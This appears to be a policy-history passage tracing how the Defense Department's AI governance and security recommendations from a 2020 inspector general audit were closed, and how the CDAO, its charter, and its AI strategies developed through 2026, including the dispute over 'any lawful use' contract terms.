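The department was already working on verifying contractors when the OIG published the audit. It had released the first version of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in January 2020, and it began phasing the program into contracts in November 2025. At the program's middle level, a company that handles sensitive unclassified information must show that it meets SP 800-171 before it wins a contract. Depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor. An outside assessment would directly address the OIG's complaint and spare contracting officers a job that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency said they could not do.

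In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the department to adopt a security policy specifically for its AI systems and to develop a security framework for the companies that supply them, covering threats such as tampering with models. These measures are closer to what the Army's task force director requested in 2020 than Recommendations B.1 and B.2 were.

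## From the Center's committees to the responsible AI offices, 2020 to 2026

The OIG closed the governance recommendations much sooner than the last of the security ones. All seven were parts of Recommendation A.1, which the OIG had addressed to the JAIC, and it had probably closed them by March 2022, less than two years after the audit. By then the JAIC had become part of a larger office. Later reviewers still found gaps in the department's AI inventory, definitions and policies, so the basis for the closures matters.

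### How the seven recommendations closed

Until 2022 the OIG published a yearly list of its open recommendations as of March 31, sorted by the office responsible. The 2021 list includes three parts of Recommendation A.1 under the DoD CIO: the central repository (A.1.e), the legal and privacy standards (A.1.f) and the collaboration strategy (A.1.g). The definition of AI (A.1.a), the classification guide (A.1.b), the inventory (A.1.c) and the tracking process (A.1.d) are not in his section or the Deputy Secretary's, so the OIG appears to have closed those four within nine months.

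This order is surprising, because the definition and the guide were the two parts on which the OIG and the CIO had failed to agree. The lists do not show which side changed its position. A message telling the components to use the AI Strategy's wording might have been enough to settle the definition. The two sides were further apart on the guide because they disagreed about which data it should cover, so one of them presumably conceded.

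The DoD OIG's 2022 list shows no part of A.1 under either official. The OIG sometimes transfers a recommendation when responsibilities change, so the last three parts could have been listed under another office. They had certainly closed by October 2025, when the OIG listed only the three security recommendations as open. If they had already closed by the 2022 list, the JAIC's pace was ordinary, since 62 percent of the recommendations that the OIG closed between March 2017 and March 2022 were less than two years old.

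The DoD OIG sometimes closes a recommendation even though the office responsible has not taken the agreed action. In the year to March 2022, it closed 17 recommendations that the department had not carried out, 14 of them because US forces had left Afghanistan. None of the 17 belonged to the CIO or the Deputy Secretary, so the JAIC's last three recommendations were probably not among them.

To close a recommendation, an office sends the DoD OIG a written explanation of what it did, with supporting documents. The yearly lists do not include these documents or the closing dates. They also do not show, for example, how many components could use the repository the OIG accepted, or whether the legal and privacy procedures applied outside the JAIC.

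### Committees, a merger and a toolkit

While these recommendations were open, and for some time after, the department kept adding to its AI governance. Some of this work overlaps with the six elements that the auditors wanted in a framework, but none of it is documented as a result of the audit.

| Step | Element it addresses | Connection to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Steering group and its responsible AI subcommittee, 2019 to 2020 | Collaboration, in part | Begun earlier |
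| Deputy Secretary's memorandum on responsible AI, May 2021 | Legal and privacy standards, indirectly | Sequence only |
| Creation of the CDAO, February 2022 | Data sharing and collaboration, potentially | Sequence only |
| Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, June 2022 | Legal and privacy standards, indirectly | Sequence only |
| Responsible AI Toolkit, November 2023 | Legal and privacy standards, in part | Sequence only |

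The committees came before the responsible AI offices. The JAIC gave the auditors a draft memorandum for the steering group in November 2019, almost five months before the OIG sent its draft report. The nine subcommittees in the CIO's reply included one on responsible AI. In 2020, the JAIC also ran a pilot course to train some of its staff as "responsible AI champions."

On May 26, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum to the department's leaders and made the JAIC responsible for coordinating how the components applied them. She set out six areas of work: governance, warfighters' trust in AI systems, AI development and purchasing, requirements validation, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce.

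In the section on trust, Hicks called for a framework for testing and evaluation, a subject missing from the auditors' six elements. Tarraf and colleagues had pressed the department on testing in 2019, so the memorandum addresses RAND's criticism more directly than the OIG's. The JAIC could have cited the memorandum as evidence for closing A.1.f, which was still open two months earlier, but there is no record that it did.

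In December 2021 Hicks ordered a merger of the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service and the office behind Advana, the department's data analytics platform. The resulting Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) began operating on February 1, 2022, and took over the JAIC's duties under section 238. Putting data policy, data tools and AI under one official removed at least one obstacle to sharing data, but it did not in itself settle what that official could require of the military services.

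The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022. It divided Hicks's six areas into tasks and made an office responsible for each. One of its products was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which project teams can use to identify where their work falls short of the ethical principles, track the problems and correct them. The CDAO built the Toolkit from existing ethical frameworks and assessments and released it in November 2023.

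The Toolkit comes closest to the practical guidance that project managers lacked in 2020, but it is voluntary, and the OIG had asked for standards. A team under pressure to deliver can skip it, and the teams that need it most may be the most likely to do so. The Pathway and the Toolkit both came out after March 2022, probably too late to have helped close A.1.

### The inventory in 2022

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's AI strategies, inventory and collaboration in a March 2022 report. These subjects overlap with A.1.c, A.1.d and A.1.g. The cut-off for the OIG's 2022 list was the same month.

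GAO found that the department had begun to identify its AI activities but that its baseline inventory had limitations, including the omission of classified activities. Officials said they would address this in later phases, but they had no overall plan setting out what a complete inventory required and by when. GAO also found that the department's AI strategies lacked some features of a comprehensive strategy, and that its components worked together through formal and informal groups while the department was still writing guidance on who was responsible for what.

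These findings show that closing the recommendations guaranteed little. A central purpose of the inventory was to let one office see everything the department was doing with AI, which was impossible without classified projects. The findings do not show that the OIG was wrong to close the recommendations. For A.1.c, it had asked for a copy of the baseline and an account of how the JAIC had checked it, and an office can supply both even if the list is incomplete.

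### The 2024 evaluation

The OIG returned to the subject in its November 2024 evaluation of the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy. The evaluators had planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI as well as how it made policy, but they narrowed the evaluation to policy when they found that basic policy documents were unfinished. The 2020 auditors had changed their plans for a similar reason. The evaluation does not mention the 2020 audit or cover the status of its recommendations.

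The most overdue document was the CDAO's charter, a directive setting out its functions, authorities and relationships with other offices. The Deputy Secretary had ordered that it be completed by June 1, 2022. In June 2024, the charter and the accompanying instruction on data, analytics and AI were still drafts. Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that the charter needed extensive coordination across the department, and that the administrative office responsible for publishing it was short of staff.

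The evaluators also found more than 60 directives, memorandums and other official documents that still named one of the four merged offices as their owner. The draft charter and instruction would incorporate or cancel only six of them. A component looking up who was responsible for part of AI policy could therefore find the name of an office that had not existed for two years.

The missing charter also caused confusion between the CDAO and the DoD CIO. Hicks had made the CDAO responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", but the CIO was responsible for the department's information technology. The two offices disagreed about what "infrastructure" meant, especially for cloud systems that include AI, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. This is better evidence of harm than anything in the governance half of the 2020 audit, because officials from both offices described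 the confusion themselves.

The offices had made some progress by the time the evaluation ended. In March 2024 the CIO handed over two instructions on data sharing, dated 2013 and 2015. The offices were also building a database to define and account for AI spending. This was sensible, but it meant the department was still working out what to count as AI spending four years after the CIO had told the OIG that components already had to report it in a yearly budget document.

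The evaluation's other criticism concerned the department's Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy, which Hicks published on November 2, 2023. The CDAO was supposed to follow it with an implementation plan, but in June 2024 the evaluators found only a draft. They warned that the CDAO might be unable to oversee the strategy without a finished plan.

The CDAO's acting deputy for policy, John Turner, objected that the office had already emailed implementation guidance to data leaders across the department. He argued that the guidance did not need its own formal signature because the Deputy Secretary had approved the strategy. He dated the email to March 2023, which must be a mistake, since the strategy did not come out until that November. March 2024 fits better, because the working group that carried out the guidance first met that month.

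Turner had a reasonable case on this point, because the working group did coordinate, whatever the status of the document behind it. The group met twice in the spring of 2024, with 44 DoD organizations represented, and agreed on a plan for measuring progress. The DoD Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the plan after the CDAO sent the office a final version.

Turner's other main objection was less successful. The evaluators had written that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI because of the missing documents. Turner called the general claim credible but wanted the report to blame the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead. The OIG refused because it had no evidence for that explanation, though it had shown little evidence for its own. The confusion over infrastructure was real, but the evaluators did not identify a project that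 had failed or been delayed because of it.

The definition of AI came up again. The OIG had wanted the implementation plan to define "key foundational terms". Turner replied that the terms belonged in formal policy and would appear in the forthcoming instruction. The OIG accepted this and made their inclusion a condition for closing its second recommendation, which covered the charter and the instruction. That recommendation was still open when the OIG published the evaluation.

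The definition that the CIO defended in 2020 came from the 2018 AI Strategy. The 2023 strategy superseded that document before the department had issued the instruction meant to contain the terms. The instruction was still a draft in June 2024, more than three years after the OIG seems to have closed recommendation A.1.a. The JAIC may well have met the recommendation in 2021 by telling components which wording to use, but if so, that solution did not last.

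### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the department placed the CDAO under its under secretary for research and engineering, and described the move as a way to speed up its use of AI. The move makes some sense, because closer ties to research could help the CDAO keep up with the technology. The JAIC's director was also already required to work on policy with the research and engineering office's technical director, under the 2019 order that made him senior official for AI.

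The August 2025 move put the CDAO further from the top of the department. Congress had moved the JAIC from the CIO to the Deputy Secretary in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, and the CDAO had kept that direct line. Tarraf and colleagues had thought regular access to the Deputy Secretary's management forum important because the JAIC could not direct the services' spending. Any draft of the charter written before the move would also have described the wrong chain of command.

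A sharper change came on January 9, 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy memorandum. It keeps the phrase "responsible AI" but gives it a different meaning. The 2020 principles dealt with human judgment, unintended bias, testing and safety. Hegseth's section on the subject contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In it, he sought to exclude from commercial models any ideological tuning that makes their answers less truthful and any usage policy that limits lawful military applications.

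He ordered the CDAO to set benchmarks for the objectivity of models within 90 days, as a main criterion for buying them. He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. He argued more broadly that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems.

The AI company Anthropic became the most prominent opponent of the contract language. In February 2026 it refused to drop its bans on the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the law had not kept pace with the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The department held that the military already has to obey the law, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may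 carry out.

The department's point about who should decide is strong, because elected governments, unlike companies, are accountable for military operations. But "any lawful use" is a safeguard only if the people running a project know what the law requires, and the 2020 auditors found project teams working out for themselves how privacy law applied to AI. If suppliers impose fewer limits, the department will depend more on its own legal and privacy standards, the subject of A.1.f.

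An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence," as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The order did not change the legal definition, so the new name does not help components decide which of their projects to count as AI.
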